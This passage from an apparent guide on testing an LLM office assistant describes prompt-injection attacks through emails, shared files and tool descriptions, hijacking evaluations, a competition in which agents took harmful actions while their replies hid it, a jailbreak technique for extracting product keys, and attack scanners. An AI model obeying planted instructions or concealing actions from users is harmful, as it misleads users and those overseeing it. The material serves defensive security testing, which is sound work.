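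| Calendar to credit | None | None | 0 | Not tested | The whole path |

The record's heading should give the date and the version of everything in the configuration, so readers can tell which assistant the results describe.

In this record, the team has tested 3 of the 20 pairs, or 15%. The direct calls to the credit tool belong to a separate set because they test a control and don't start from an entry point. A developer can do much more with this record than with a scanner's 100%, because the record identifies the hole in the credit tool and shows that attachments are the next thing to try. It also distinguishes "0 successes" from "not tested", a difference that a list of pass rates can easily hide.

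In the shared-drive row, the planted sentence reached the model in only 12 of the 20 attempts, so only those 12 test whether the model would follow it. The other 8 show that the search doesn't always retrieve the policy, but that gives little protection against a worker who can edit several documents.

### Experiments behind the advice

OWASP's instructions are expert guidance and don't rest on a trial showing that teams that follow them find more flaws. But experiments are relevant to some of the recommendations, and several of those experiments use the same test environment, AgentDojo.

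Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built the test cases in *AgentDojo* much as the office assistant's team built its grid. AgentDojo simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, with working tools and invented data. Each environment has a list of user tasks, such as paying a bill, and a list of injection tasks, such as sending money to the attacker. The framework pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment and plants the attack where an outsider could plausibly write, such as in the body of an email. The office suite's 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks make 240 cases. Slack adds 105, travel 140 and banking 144, for a total of 629.

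After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated environment to see whether the agent has transferred money or sent an email. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacked the agent might also hijack the judge.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 combinations in AgentDojo, up from the original 629. Completing the original cases would therefore cover less than 70% of a set that size. The company would still need its own grid even if it used the full set, because AgentDojo has no tool for crediting customers' accounts. It could copy AgentDojo's method by writing its own user tasks and attacker's goals, with a check on the test database for each.

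#### Does the delivery route matter?

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, used AgentDojo to test whether a result for one delivery route holds for another. They gave 13 models a tool under the attacker's control. The same attack text came at the end of the tool's output in one condition and at the end of its description in the other, with everything else unchanged.

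The attack succeeded against Gemini-3-Flash 8.8% of the time through the output and 74.6% through the description. For GPT-4.1, the output route was the more successful one, at 54.9% against 6.8% for the description. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (45%) changed order when the route changed. That is close to the half expected if the two rankings were unrelated, although some of the swaps may be between models with nearly equal rates.

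The effect on absolute risk was smaller for most models. Testing only tool output underestimated the worse of the two rates by an average of 9.1 percentage points, but the median was 1.4 because two models accounted for much of the average. The effectiveness of defences also depended on the attack route. Marking external text or repeating the user's instruction helped considerably against attacks in tool output, but left models much more exposed to attacks in descriptions. A filter that took the descriptions into account reduced exposure to both.

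The study by Sakib and colleagues is a good reason not to copy a result from one row of the grid to another, even though strangers can't write to the office assistant's tool descriptions and the study didn't compare emails with shared files or calendar invitations. When the researchers used three of the environments to pick the riskier route for each model, the choice was right for the fourth 77% of the time. A team short of time could therefore try each route on a few tasks and spend most of its effort on the worst one.

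#### Can a detector rely on the reply?

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that supports the advice to check for changes of state. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the competition with several AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a planted message makes it mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Neither the user nor a detector that read only the reply would see anything wrong.

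Attacks succeeded against every model, with rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, so its reply also met the competition's conditions in roughly half of those cases. The contestants were trying to produce clean replies. An attacker who didn't care about this might leave more traces, but a thief has an obvious reason to hide them.

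The competition also shows why a record needs results for each path. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, yet contestants found at least one successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Dziemian and colleagues call this share "coverage", but it measures how many scenarios the attackers broke, not how many they tried. The average is little reassurance to a company that runs one of those 13 scenarios every day. However, contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which tool call to aim for, while a stranger writing to the office assistant would have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, in which the agent gets a single turn.

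### New attacks on the same cases

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute published an evaluation that shows how much can depend on the wording of the attacks. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and has since changed its name again, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* records. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, its parent agency.)

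CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* used AgentDojo to test agents running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of user tasks from the office suite environment and tested them on the tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, although they were not written for those.

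The model is long out of date, but the comparison still shows a limit of measuring coverage by pairs of tasks. The coverage fraction would have been the same for the old attacks and the new ones. A team that ran only the old attacks could truthfully have reported full coverage and an 11% success rate, while underestimating a determined attacker's success rate by a factor of seven.

The staff also found that AgentDojo had no cases in which an attacker ran their own code on the user's computer, stole data in bulk or sent personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. They added cases for all three and frequently got the agent to comply.

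CAISI then looked closely at five injection tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the tasks differed widely. Running a malicious script had a high success rate and was very dangerous. Stealing files succeeded less often, but CAISI warns against dismissing it, since it would do far more damage than a harmless email. The average gives all five tasks equal weight, so it is useful only to someone who considers them equally important.

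When the staff tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every case had had the same 57% chance on each independent attempt, the rate would have been very close to 100%. Some cases must therefore have been much harder than others, and about a fifth never succeeded in 25 attempts. Repetition mostly exposes attacks that work some of the time. Repeating a payload that the model always detects does little, so a tester would do better to write a different one.

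CAISI has applied similar tests to newer models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, in a simulated environment, agents based on the most secure of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow malicious instructions. This kind of ratio can help a company choose a model, but it doesn't show how often the better models fail, since rates of 12% and 1% give the same ratio as rates of 60% and 5%.

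### What can zero successes show?

The invented record above has no successes in 50 attempts to get a credit by email. If the attempts were independent and each had the same chance $p$ of success, the chance of seeing none would be $(1-p)^{50}$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

So the true success rate could still be nearly 6%. When the number of attempts is large, dividing 3 by that number gives about the same bound as the exact formula. The shared-drive row has only 12 useful attempts, which is too few for this approximation, so we use the exact formula and get a bound of 22%.

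Fifty attempts will often miss a lower success rate, because if the true rate were 1%, the testers would see no successes about 60% of the time. Lowering the upper bound to 1% takes about 300 attempts with no successes, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. For a severe path, the company will usually gain more from adding a limit to the credit tool and checking it with a few direct calls than from sending thousands of test emails.

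The bound also assumes that the attempts are independent, but those in the record may not be, because they consist of 10 wordings run 5 times each. If each wording either always works on this model or never does, the repeats add no information. The testers then effectively have 10 attempts, which raises the bound to 26%. Setting the model's randomness to zero makes this problem worse, because repeated runs will tend to give the same response.

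More importantly, the bound applies only to the payloads that the testers sent, or at most to others from the same source. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from their competition on other models. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked at least 44% of the time on every other model. None of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a model that anyone can download, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. To help other researchers without arming attackers, the organisers published 95 of the Qwen attacks that hadn't worked on any of the closed models. If the office assistant runs on one of those closed models, the company could send all 95, see no successes and calculate an upper bound of about 3%. The calculation would be correct, but the organisers chose those attacks because they fail on such models.

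The same caution applies to CAISI's 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which reports that publicly available hijacking attacks never succeeded. CAISI concludes only that the model is "probably more robust" than other open-weight models, and in its summary calls it "potentially" more robust than other Chinese ones. That restraint is sensible, given how far the success rate rose in the 2025 evaluation once people wrote attacks for the specific model being tested. New attacks also keep appearing. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has held its competition repeatedly, most recently in August 2026.

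Attacks should also be retested several times after a fix. Many of the competition's successful attacks failed when the organisers reran them on the same model. Suppose a payload works half the time and a developer changes the system prompt to stop it. If the change did nothing, a single retest would still have a 50% chance of coming out clean, but five in a row would all come out clean only about 3% of the time. The tester should also try new wordings, because the change may block only the original wording and leave the underlying vulnerability in place.

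## Can a scanner find the tools and data paths by itself?

A team would need days to fill in the grid and the coverage record for the office assistant, and would have to redo part of it whenever the developers added a tool. Programs can now do some of this work. One kind lists an application's tools and writes attacks for each one. Another reads the source code, drafts a threat model and tests what it finds. If a program can do all that overnight after every change, a threat model written by people looks slow and expensive to produce, and likely to be out of date.

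A scanner can do a good part of this work by itself. How much it can do depends on what it has access to, which may be only a conversation with the application, or may include the application's list of tools, its source code or the team's own documents.

### Asking the application

Garak's agent probe works from the outside, through conversation. The documentation for garak describes these steps:

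1. The probe reads a file that gives the agent's purpose and the name and description of each tool. If the file lists no tools, the probe asks the agent which ones it has, and an attacker model converts the answer into the same format.
2. The attacker model analyses what each tool does and looks for weaknesses in it.
3. The attacker model writes an attack on that tool, and the probe sends it to the agent.
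4. The attacker model judges from the agent's response whether the attack worked. If it failed, the model writes an improved version, which the probe sends in a new conversation.
5. The attack stops when an attempt succeeds, or by default after five attempts on a tool.

This improves on fixed prompts. Given the office assistant's credit tool, the attacker model would probably write a request to credit a particular account, which a general catalogue may not contain. The probe is off by default, so a team has to select it.

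The file in the first step is a small piece of a threat model. It has fields for two of the details the team recorded about each tool, its name and what it does, but none for the identity the tool uses, its permissions or who can write to the mailbox. Someone could write in the description that a credit must never exceed the order's price, which would give the attacker model a limit to try to break. But that person would have done the threat modelling before the scan began.

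Leaving the file empty saves this effort but makes the test depend on the agent's answer. The agent may leave out a tool because its system prompt forbids discussing it, or may name one that doesn't exist. An MCP server can also offer different tools to different accounts, so a scan from a junior employee's account could miss a refund tool that only managers have. Even if the office assistant listed all its tools, it would probably omit remote images, because the model never calls a tool to display them.

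Scanners for ordinary websites have long had the same difficulty. They explore a site by following links and filling in forms, and can only attack the pages they reach. If a refund form appears only after a customer has placed an order, a scanner that never places one will not test the form. Doupé and colleagues published a "state-aware" web scanner in 2012 for sites that change in this way. For both websites and agents, a clean report looks the same whether the scanner tested the refund function or never found it.

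A scanner that judges success from the conversation can be wrong, like any detector that reads only the reply, because the reply may not match what happened. The office assistant might reply "I have issued the credit" when the call failed, or issue the credit and not mention it, so a team should compare the probe's log with the balances in a test database.

If the company runs the probe through the chat window, the probe can test at most 3 of the 16 pairs in the grid (chat to email, chat to web request and chat to credit). Its log could still accurately record attacks on all six tools.

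### Tests written for the application

Promptfoo, another open-source scanner, starts from a description of the application. Webster explains in *Promptfoo vs Garak* that it analyses the system prompt and the application's purpose, then has a model write attacks to suit them. For an HR chatbot, an attack might ask for all the engineering salaries, or claim to come from the chief executive and demand former employees' records. For applications that search documents, promptfoo tests for planted instructions, corrupted entries, and documents shown to people who lack permission to open them. Its tests for agents include pressure over several turns, poisoned memory, and altered parameters in calls to other systems.

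These tests are much closer to the office assistant's grid than a planted sentence about the Eiffel Tower is. But Webster is the chief executive of the company that makes promptfoo, and his comparison contains no measured results. It is evidence of what promptfoo is designed to test, and none about how many flaws it finds. It also undersells garak, calling its agent security "limited" and its focus single-turn, although garak's agent probe revises its attack on each tool over several attempts. (Webster has half a point, since each of those attempts starts a new conversation.)

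To test for leaked documents, such a scanner still needs information from its user. A model can write many requests for personnel files, but it can't determine from the system prompt whether the employee making the request is allowed to read them. The team has to supply test accounts and specify which documents each account may open.

Garak's developers are trying another way to fit tests to an application, called *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)*. It separates an attack's technique from its intent, the behaviour the attack is meant to produce. For example, one technique has the user reminisce about a dead relative who used to recite something at bedtime. If the operator combines it with the intent "give product keys for computer software", garak writes prompts asking for a Windows activation code as a lullaby. Garak's report shows which techniques produced which behaviours.

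The design also includes a record of what the target does when nobody attacks it. If a chatbot gives out product keys to anyone who asks, obtaining one with a jailbreak doesn't show that the jailbreak worked.

Garak's documentation describes the feature as "experimental and incomplete as of July 2026". Despite its name, it doesn't look for tools or data paths. Its context is a set of behaviours that the operator selects from garak's list, and a policy marks each one as allowed, forbidden or undecided. This works for a rule such as "no hate speech", but not for the office assistant's rule about addresses, because the assistant should give a customer's address only to that customer.

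### Reading the tool list

A program with access to the application's configuration can request the list of tools from each MCP server without querying the model. It can then label each tool with the parts of Willison's trifecta that it supplies (untrusted content, private data or a way to send data out) and flag every combination that supplies all three, such as the one in the GitHub server that Invariant Labs attacked.

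The check takes seconds and needs no attack, but its accuracy depends on the labels, which come from the tools' descriptions. If the office assistant's drive tool is described as "searches company documents", a program would probably label it as an internal source. The team knows that the drive also holds outside content, because employees save customers' attachments there.

The program is also likely to make the opposite mistake and report an exit that doesn't exist. For example, the email tool's input format may accept any recipient while code on the server rejects all outside addresses. Each flagged combination is therefore a candidate attack path that someone has to check by reading the code or sending an attack.

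### Following text through the code

AgentFuzz does both automatically, for one class of flaw. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, built it to find places where text from a user's prompt reaches a dangerous operation, such as running code or querying a database, without a proper check. Security researchers call the dangerous operation a sink. AgentFuzz is a fuzzer, a program that runs software on many generated inputs and watches what happens. It works like this:

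1. It searches the agent's source code for calls to any function on a fixed list of sinks, and traces the chain of functions that leads to each call.
2. A language model reads the names in that chain and writes an everyday request that should lead the agent to use this part of the code.
3. AgentFuzz sends the request, records which functions ran, and scores the request by how close it came to the sink.
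4. It revises the best requests. It may reword a request so that the agent picks the right tool, or work out what an argument must contain to pass a condition in the code.
5. Once a request reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless payload, such as a command to print the number 1, and monitors whether the payload arrives.

One of the flaws shows why the source code matters. A popular agent had a document search tool with a permission check. If the search text contained the string "source_doc", the tool ran whatever followed the colon as Python code. Someone writing a general catalogue of attacks is unlikely to think of that string, but anyone who reads the tool's code can see it.

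Liu and colleagues ran AgentFuzz on 20 widely used open-source agents, all running GPT-4o. It examined 828 calls to sinks and reported 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of the agents. The researchers confirmed by hand that an attacker could exploit every flaw, although 14 required a prompt injection to get a malicious payload past the model and 5 required an escape from a sandbox. An earlier tool that relied mainly on static analysis (examining code without running it) found 10 of the same flaws and raised 332 false alarms.

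They then replaced the tailored requests with stock payloads and prompts from existing scanners, and left the rest of AgentFuzz unchanged. This weakened version found 19 of the 34 flaws. This is the best evidence here that knowing an application's structure helps to find real flaws. An ordinary catalogue would probably find even fewer, because the weakened version could still use the source code to improve its prompts.

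Liu and colleagues checked by hand 83 of the 794 calls that AgentFuzz had classified as safe, and found that one was vulnerable. If the same rate held for all 794, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws and found roughly three-quarters of the total. Because the sample contained only one vulnerable call, the true number missed could be as high as fifty or so. They also report that AgentFuzz found 97% of flaws, but this figure is less informative because it comes from a comparison with a list that consists almost entirely of AgentFuzz's own findings.

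AgentFuzz tests one prompt at a time, but the flaw in the sample needed two messages because the agent stored the payload after the first and ran it only after the second. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) applies the same kind of testing to flaws that involve several tools in a workflow. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced text from prompts to dangerous operations in 75 open-source repositories. Developers confirmed 7 of the vulnerabilities and have fixed 5 of those 7.

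AgentFuzz would suit the part of the office assistant that fetches web pages, because its list of dangers includes making a server send requests to internal addresses. The credit tool is harder to cover. A developer could add it to the list of sinks, but AgentFuzz recognises an attack by its payload, such as a command where there should be a search term. A call to credit €500 to a customer's account contains no foreign code and looks like normal use of the tool. It is an attack only because the order cost €40, so someone would have to write a check that compares the credit with the price of the order. Liu and colleagues also assume that the attacker is the user who types the prompt, so their design does not cover a stranger who writes to the company's mailbox.

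### A threat model generated from a repository

OpenAI's Codex Security is the closest match to the overnight program in the objection, because it writes a threat model and then scans with it. According to *Codex Security Agent* (2026), OpenAI revealed it as Aardvark in October 2025 and launched it as Codex Security on 6 March 2026. OpenAI still describes it as a research preview (*Codex Security*).

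According to OpenAI's *FAQ* for Codex Security, the system builds its threat model by first prompting a model to summarise the repository's architecture and the points where an attacker could get in, and to classify the type of repository. Specialised extractors then collect further details, and the system merges everything into a project overview. Using this overview as context, Codex Security reviews the repository's history and each new change, tries to reproduce suspected flaws in an isolated container, and proposes fixes for a person to review.

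The overview affects what the scan finds. OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* advises users to edit the overview first if findings miss the areas they care about or turn up in unexpected places. Its example of a useful overview, for a service that changes customers' accounts, names the inputs, an internal identity service and a route for billing changes, then directs reviewers to login checks, file uploads and the trust between services. A developer could write this in five minutes, and a good model could draft most of it from the code.

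OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that the beta version scanned more than 1.2 million commits (saved changes to code) in 30 days and identified 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. It also reports that false positives fell by more than half during the beta. These are OpenAI's own figures, and it gives neither the starting false-positive rate nor an estimate of the flaws missed. OpenAI adds that critical issues appeared in under 0.1% of commits, which shows that the tool raises few critical alarms but not that those alarms are correct. The flaws it lists publicly are real and serious, including memory errors in GnuTLS and login bypasses in GOGS, but they are in conventional software, so they give little indication of how well Codex Security would find a path from a stranger's email to a credit.

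If the company connects the office assistant's repository, Codex Security could find the seven actions in the tool table, including the display of remote images, which the agent itself would probably not mention. It could also detect that every tool runs under one service account and that no code compares a credit with the order's price. A capable model might well guess that this check is needed, as a human reviewer would. But it couldn't guess that account managers may add a goodwill gesture of up to €100, or that temporary workers can edit the returns policy, unless someone had put those facts in the repository.

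In its documentation, OpenAI tells users to update the threat model to match their architecture, trust boundaries and business context, and says the product does not replace "human threat assessment".

Letting one program write both the map and the tests is also risky. If the generated overview labels the shared drive a trusted internal source, the scan will probably include few attacks that start there. A team that measured coverage against the same overview could then report 100%, because the drive would be missing from both the tests and the list of things to test. Someone who knows how the company uses the drive needs to read the overview before anyone measures coverage against it.

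### Tools that draft the threat model

Researchers have also built or proposed tools that produce a threat model as the end result. The three below differ greatly in how much testing stands behind them:

| Tool | Input | Output | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThreMoLIA (April 2025) | Design documents, diagrams, earlier threat models | A threat model with a quality score | One early trial with ChatGPT; the rest planned |
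| ASTRIDE (December 2025) | A diagram of the system | Threats by component, with countermeasures | Training curves and example outputs |
| ThreatForest (July 2026) | A source code repository | Threats, attack trees and countermeasures | Seven sample applications, graded by language models |

*ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) proposes retrieving a company's design documents and old threat models, having a language model write a new threat model from them, and regenerating it when the architecture changes. This would give the language model access to business knowledge that never appears in code, provided that someone wrote it down. In their only trial, the researchers described a simple application to ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo and asked for a threat model. ChatGPT offered to cover either the whole system or one component and asked which list of threats to use. The trial gives little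 evidence of what a finished tool could do. The researchers also note that there is no agreed benchmark for threat models, so they would have to build one before they could show that theirs worked.

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) is a working prototype that adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks on AI agents. Three models that can read images each analyse the diagram, and a fourth combines their answers. Bandara and colleagues trained the image models on about 1,200 automatically generated diagrams. Before training, one model found only prompt injection in an example diagram. After training, it also found poisoned context and unsafe use of tools. Bandara and colleagues say that the system improves accuracy significantly, but they support this with examples and training curves and give no accuracy figure. They also acknowledge signs that a model had fitted its training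 examples too closely. ASTRIDE can only analyse what is in the diagram, so if the office assistant's team had left out the library that converts PDF attachments, ASTRIDE could not have found it.

*ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon Web Services, has by far the most thorough evaluation. It describes a chain of agents that reads a repository, identifies threats and expands each one into an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into steps. The chain pauses three times so that people can first correct its description of the system, then answer an interviewer agent's questions, and finally review the threats and point out what is missing.

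One threat ThreatForest identified for a generative AI chatbot was that an insider with database access could read stored conversations, including personal data the chatbot's filters had failed to remove. This is a good find that no probe sent to the model would have produced. The office assistant's log poses the same kind of threat.

Three language models graded all the output on a scale from 0 to 1, and a fourth could only confirm or lower their grades. Threats averaged 0.63, attack trees 0.64 and countermeasures 0.68, all between "acceptable" and "good". The step that matched each attack to a public catalogue of known techniques scored only 0.29.

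Leo and colleagues also gave the whole job to the same model in a single call. The single call scored slightly higher overall than the full ThreatForest system (0.68 against 0.63) and cost $1.33 per application instead of $7.78. ThreatForest produced about 240 attack steps per application against 87, and Leo and colleagues regard this breadth as its main advantage. But a longer list isn't necessarily more complete. ThreatForest wrote exactly 12 threats for each of the seven applications, from a travel booking site to a car factory, which suggests that the number came more from its instructions than from the applications.

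The evaluation doesn't measure what the drafts missed, because the graders scored completeness using ThreatForest's own description of the application. If that description left out a data source, the graders could not have noticed. A better test would use applications that already had expert-written threat models and count how many of the experts' threats the tool found, though the experts' lists would have gaps too.

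Until someone runs such a test, a generated threat model is best treated as a first draft. It costs only $1.33, and correcting a draft is usually easier than starting from scratch. But a tidy document with 240 attack steps looks finished, so a reviewer may check the listed steps without considering what is missing.

### Which facts need people?

For the office assistant, the work divides roughly like this:

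| Question | What a program can read | What people have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools exist, and what arguments do they take? | Tool lists and code | Little, if the program reads the live configuration |
| Which calls does the assistant make? | Code and tool logs | Which of them are unexpected |
| What may the service account do? | Permission settings | Which permissions the job needs |
| Who can write to the shared drive? | Permission settings | That staff save customers' attachments there |
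| How large may a credit be? | Prices in the order database | The rule on goodwill credits |
| Which harms will the company accept? | Past decisions, if anyone recorded them | A decision by someone with the authority to make it |

Programs are better than people at answering the first two questions, because people get bored and forget tools. The next three questions have answers too, but some are in other departments' records or known only to employees. A company can make more of these answers available to a program by writing them down, for example by storing the rule on goodwill credits beside the credit tool's code.

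Unlike the others, the last question may not have an answer yet. Someone can tell from the code that the assistant sends its summaries to customers unchecked. But the company's managers have to decide whether to accept an occasional false statement about nuts, and they may not have thought about it until someone asked.

The company can combine the two kinds of work by having a program extract the live tool list at every release and compare it with the team's tool table. If the calendar tool is in the list but not in the table, the company holds the release until someone fills in the other columns, including who can send an invitation and what the assistant may do with one.

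## What do threat models miss, and when do they go out of date?

Comparing the live tool list with the tool table at every release would reveal a new calendar tool. It would miss threats that nobody on the team had thought of and changes that leave the list the same, such as a wider permission on an existing tool.

### Three methods on one email system

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tested threat modelling methods made for AI on the email-processing system they had diagrammed. Their literature search in June 2025 returned 337 papers, of which they judged eight suitable. They chose three methods from these:

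- The AI-as-a-Service framework groups what needs protecting into data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE threats for each group.
- ADMIn starts from attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
- ThreatFinderAI adds symbols for prompts and pre-trained models to the diagram, and its software suggests threats from public catalogues of AI attacks.

They analysed only the processes that rely on generative AI and the data flowing in and out of them. They then compared the threats each method found with the 2025 edition of OWASP's list for LLM applications. One of the ten categories, vector and embedding weaknesses, didn't apply to this system. Their results for the other nine were:

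| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | No | No | No |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
| Misinformation | No | No | No |
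| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Categories covered** | **3 of 9** | **4 of 9** | **4 of 9** |

ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI covered the same four categories, and the AI-as-a-Service framework covered three of those four, so a team that applied all three methods would still have covered only four of the nine. For the office assistant, the missing categories include some of the most practical problems. The credit tool with no limit comes under excessive agency, and the outside library that converts PDF attachments comes under supply chain vulnerabilities. None of the methods had diagram symbols or catalogue entries for outside libraries, so nothing in them would have prompted an analyst to consider the PDF library.

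The AI-as-a-Service framework's failure to cover prompt injection may be partly a matter of naming. It includes "evasion" attacks, where someone manipulates outside input to change the model's behavior, which fairly describes an injected email. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues did the matching themselves and assigned a category only when the match was clear, which may have lowered the counts. But they counted a category as covered if a method found any threat in it, so covering four of nine categories doesn't mean finding four-ninths of the threats.

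Seven members of the company's development team also rated the methods. They preferred ThreatFinderAI on every measure, and they rated all three methods lowest on threats that involve people's behaviour. One team member called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team wouldn't have noticed the risk of leaks through cloud services on its own. This fits Jedrzejewski and colleagues' warning that ordinary security practice is likely to overlook threats specific to LLMs. But the seven had only read a report on the methods, not applied them, so their ratings of the effort involved are guesses. The study also covers only one system, and the results might have been different for an assistant with more powerful tools.

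### How many threats do analysts overlook?

Analysts also overlook threats that their method includes. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) measured how much analysts found with STRIDE. Forty-one master's students in ten teams used a published catalogue of threats to analyse parts of an online newspaper publishing system that had no language model. They had three lectures and a supervised lab session, then about ten days to finish. Two of the researchers decided which catalogue entries applied to the system and graded the teams' reports against them.

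On average, a team found 21 correct threats, reported 5 incorrect ones and overlooked 39. The average share found was 36%, even though the students had the catalogue of threats in front of them. Threats that weren't in the catalogue didn't count as overlooked, so the true share found could be even lower. The following year, four more teams analysed a version of the system with login and access controls, and found 31% of the threats.

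The student teams found between 8 and 53 correct threats each, and teams that spent more hours did not find more. The students didn't seem to realise how much they had missed. Teams that rated the search as harder tended to find more threats, so a team that finds the work easy may not have looked closely.

Professionals might do better than students, although Scandariato and colleagues quote a report that most practitioners at Microsoft had at most two hours of training, less than these students received. The exercise was useful despite the omissions. Before the STRIDE analysis, the researchers asked the four later teams for login requirements, and all four teams only assumed that some kind of login existed. After it, they asked for secure channels for passwords, time limits on sessions and monitoring for suspicious login attempts.

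In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 98 students to judge which threats in a list were real and which were invented. When the students had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages, adding a data flow diagram did not significantly affect their performance.

A related experiment tested whether extra material of any kind helps people judge threats. Its plan, *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), notes that threat analysis does not guarantee completeness, so practitioners often waste time rechecking the material to assure themselves they have done a "complete job". Mbaka (2025), in *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment*, reports that participants with some extra material did no better than those with none, and that adding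 more didn't help either.

These experiments tested whether people can reject a false threat on a list. Noticing that a threat is missing is a different skill, and an accurate diagram may help more with that, but many diagrams are inaccurate. *Checking Threat Modeling Data Flow Diagrams for Implementation Conformance and Security* (Abi-Antoun, Wang and Torr, 2006) warned that diagrams drawn informally and reviewed by hand may not include every entry point in the finished software. Even an accurate diagram leaves a lot out. *Security Threat Modeling* (Sion, Yskout and colleagues) points out that the notation's designers deliberately kept it simple. For example, a line from the shared drive to the office assistant doesn't show that a temporary worker can edit the returns policy.

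### A missing threat can raise the coverage figure

Suppose the company's telephone system transcribes voicemails and emails them to the customer mailbox from an internal address. The office assistant's developers don't know about this because they never deal with voicemail. A caller can dictate an instruction that the assistant will read and may trust more than a stranger's email, because it seems to come from a colleague.

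With the calendar connected, the grid has 20 pairs. If the team has tested them all, it will report 100% coverage. Voicemail is a further entry point with four pairs of its own, so the team has actually tested 20 of 24, or 83%. The general relation, if every item on the team's list is a real one, is

$$\frac{\text{tested}}{\text{real}} = \frac{\text{tested}}{\text{listed}} \times \frac{\text{listed}}{\text{real}}.$$

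A coverage report gives only the fraction of listed threats that were tested. A team that listed 36% of the relevant threats, as the students did on average, and tested everything on its list would report 100% coverage with 64% of the relevant threats untested. Nobody knows what fraction of the relevant threats a team has listed for a real system, because a team that knew which threats were missing would add them.

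This gives a team a bad incentive if its manager judges it by the percentage. Discovering the voicemail route lowers the figure from 100% to 83%, but the team faces no consequences for missing it until someone exploits it. The team can reduce the problem by reporting how many entry points and actions it has added since the last review, and how it found them.

### Finding what the model left out

A tester is more likely to find omissions by working without the grid. The company could give someone a goal, such as obtaining an undeserved credit, and a day to pursue it in a test copy of the assistant. A sensible tester would start by reading a week's messages in the mailbox and working out who wrote each one, and would probably find the voicemails within a few hours. The team should add voicemails to the grid even if the tester's attack fails, because it may work on a different model next year.

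A broad scan can also help, because the people who wrote its probes didn't know the team's assumptions about its assistant. One probe might get the model to put a script in its reply, which the chat page then runs. This is improper output handling, which all three methods missed on the email system. The most important hits are those that don't fit anywhere in the threat model. If there are none, the team has learned little, because a scan through the chat window would never find the voicemail route.

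An incident is the most damaging way to discover an omission from a threat model. After one, the team should check whether the grid contained the attack path. If it did, a control failed or someone accepted the risk. Otherwise, the team needs to find out why the path was missing. If nobody asked the staff who run the telephone system, for example, nobody may have asked those who run the website's contact form either. A team can also learn from other companies' incidents without suffering the damage itself. After EchoLeak, any team that allowed images only from approved domains could have checked whether any of those domains would fetch other addresses on request.

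The experiment by Scandariato and colleagues suggests that a second analysis would also find many threats that the first missed. In the two categories with the most omissions, the researchers found no particular threat that teams repeatedly missed, so different teams seem to have missed different threats. If two teams each found 36% of the threats independently, together they would find $1-0.64^2$, or 59%. Real teams share training and checklists, so the gain would probably be smaller. The second analyst should work from the live system and see the first analyst's list only at the end, because someone who reads the list first will tend to check what is on it.

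The overlap between the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many attack paths both analysts missed. Suppose Anna finds 20 paths and Ben finds 15, with 10 on both lists. Ben found half of Anna's paths. If he also found half of all paths, the total is about 30. Together they have found 25, so around 5 are still missing. Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. For threats, the estimate is usually too low because some paths are easier for everyone to find than others.

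### Changes that make a correct model wrong

Even a complete threat model describes the application only as it was on a particular date. In a February 2026 post on its development practices, Microsoft warns that model updates, new tools and changes in how agents behave outpace traditional reviews. Some of these changes happen without a release, so a check that runs only at release will miss them.

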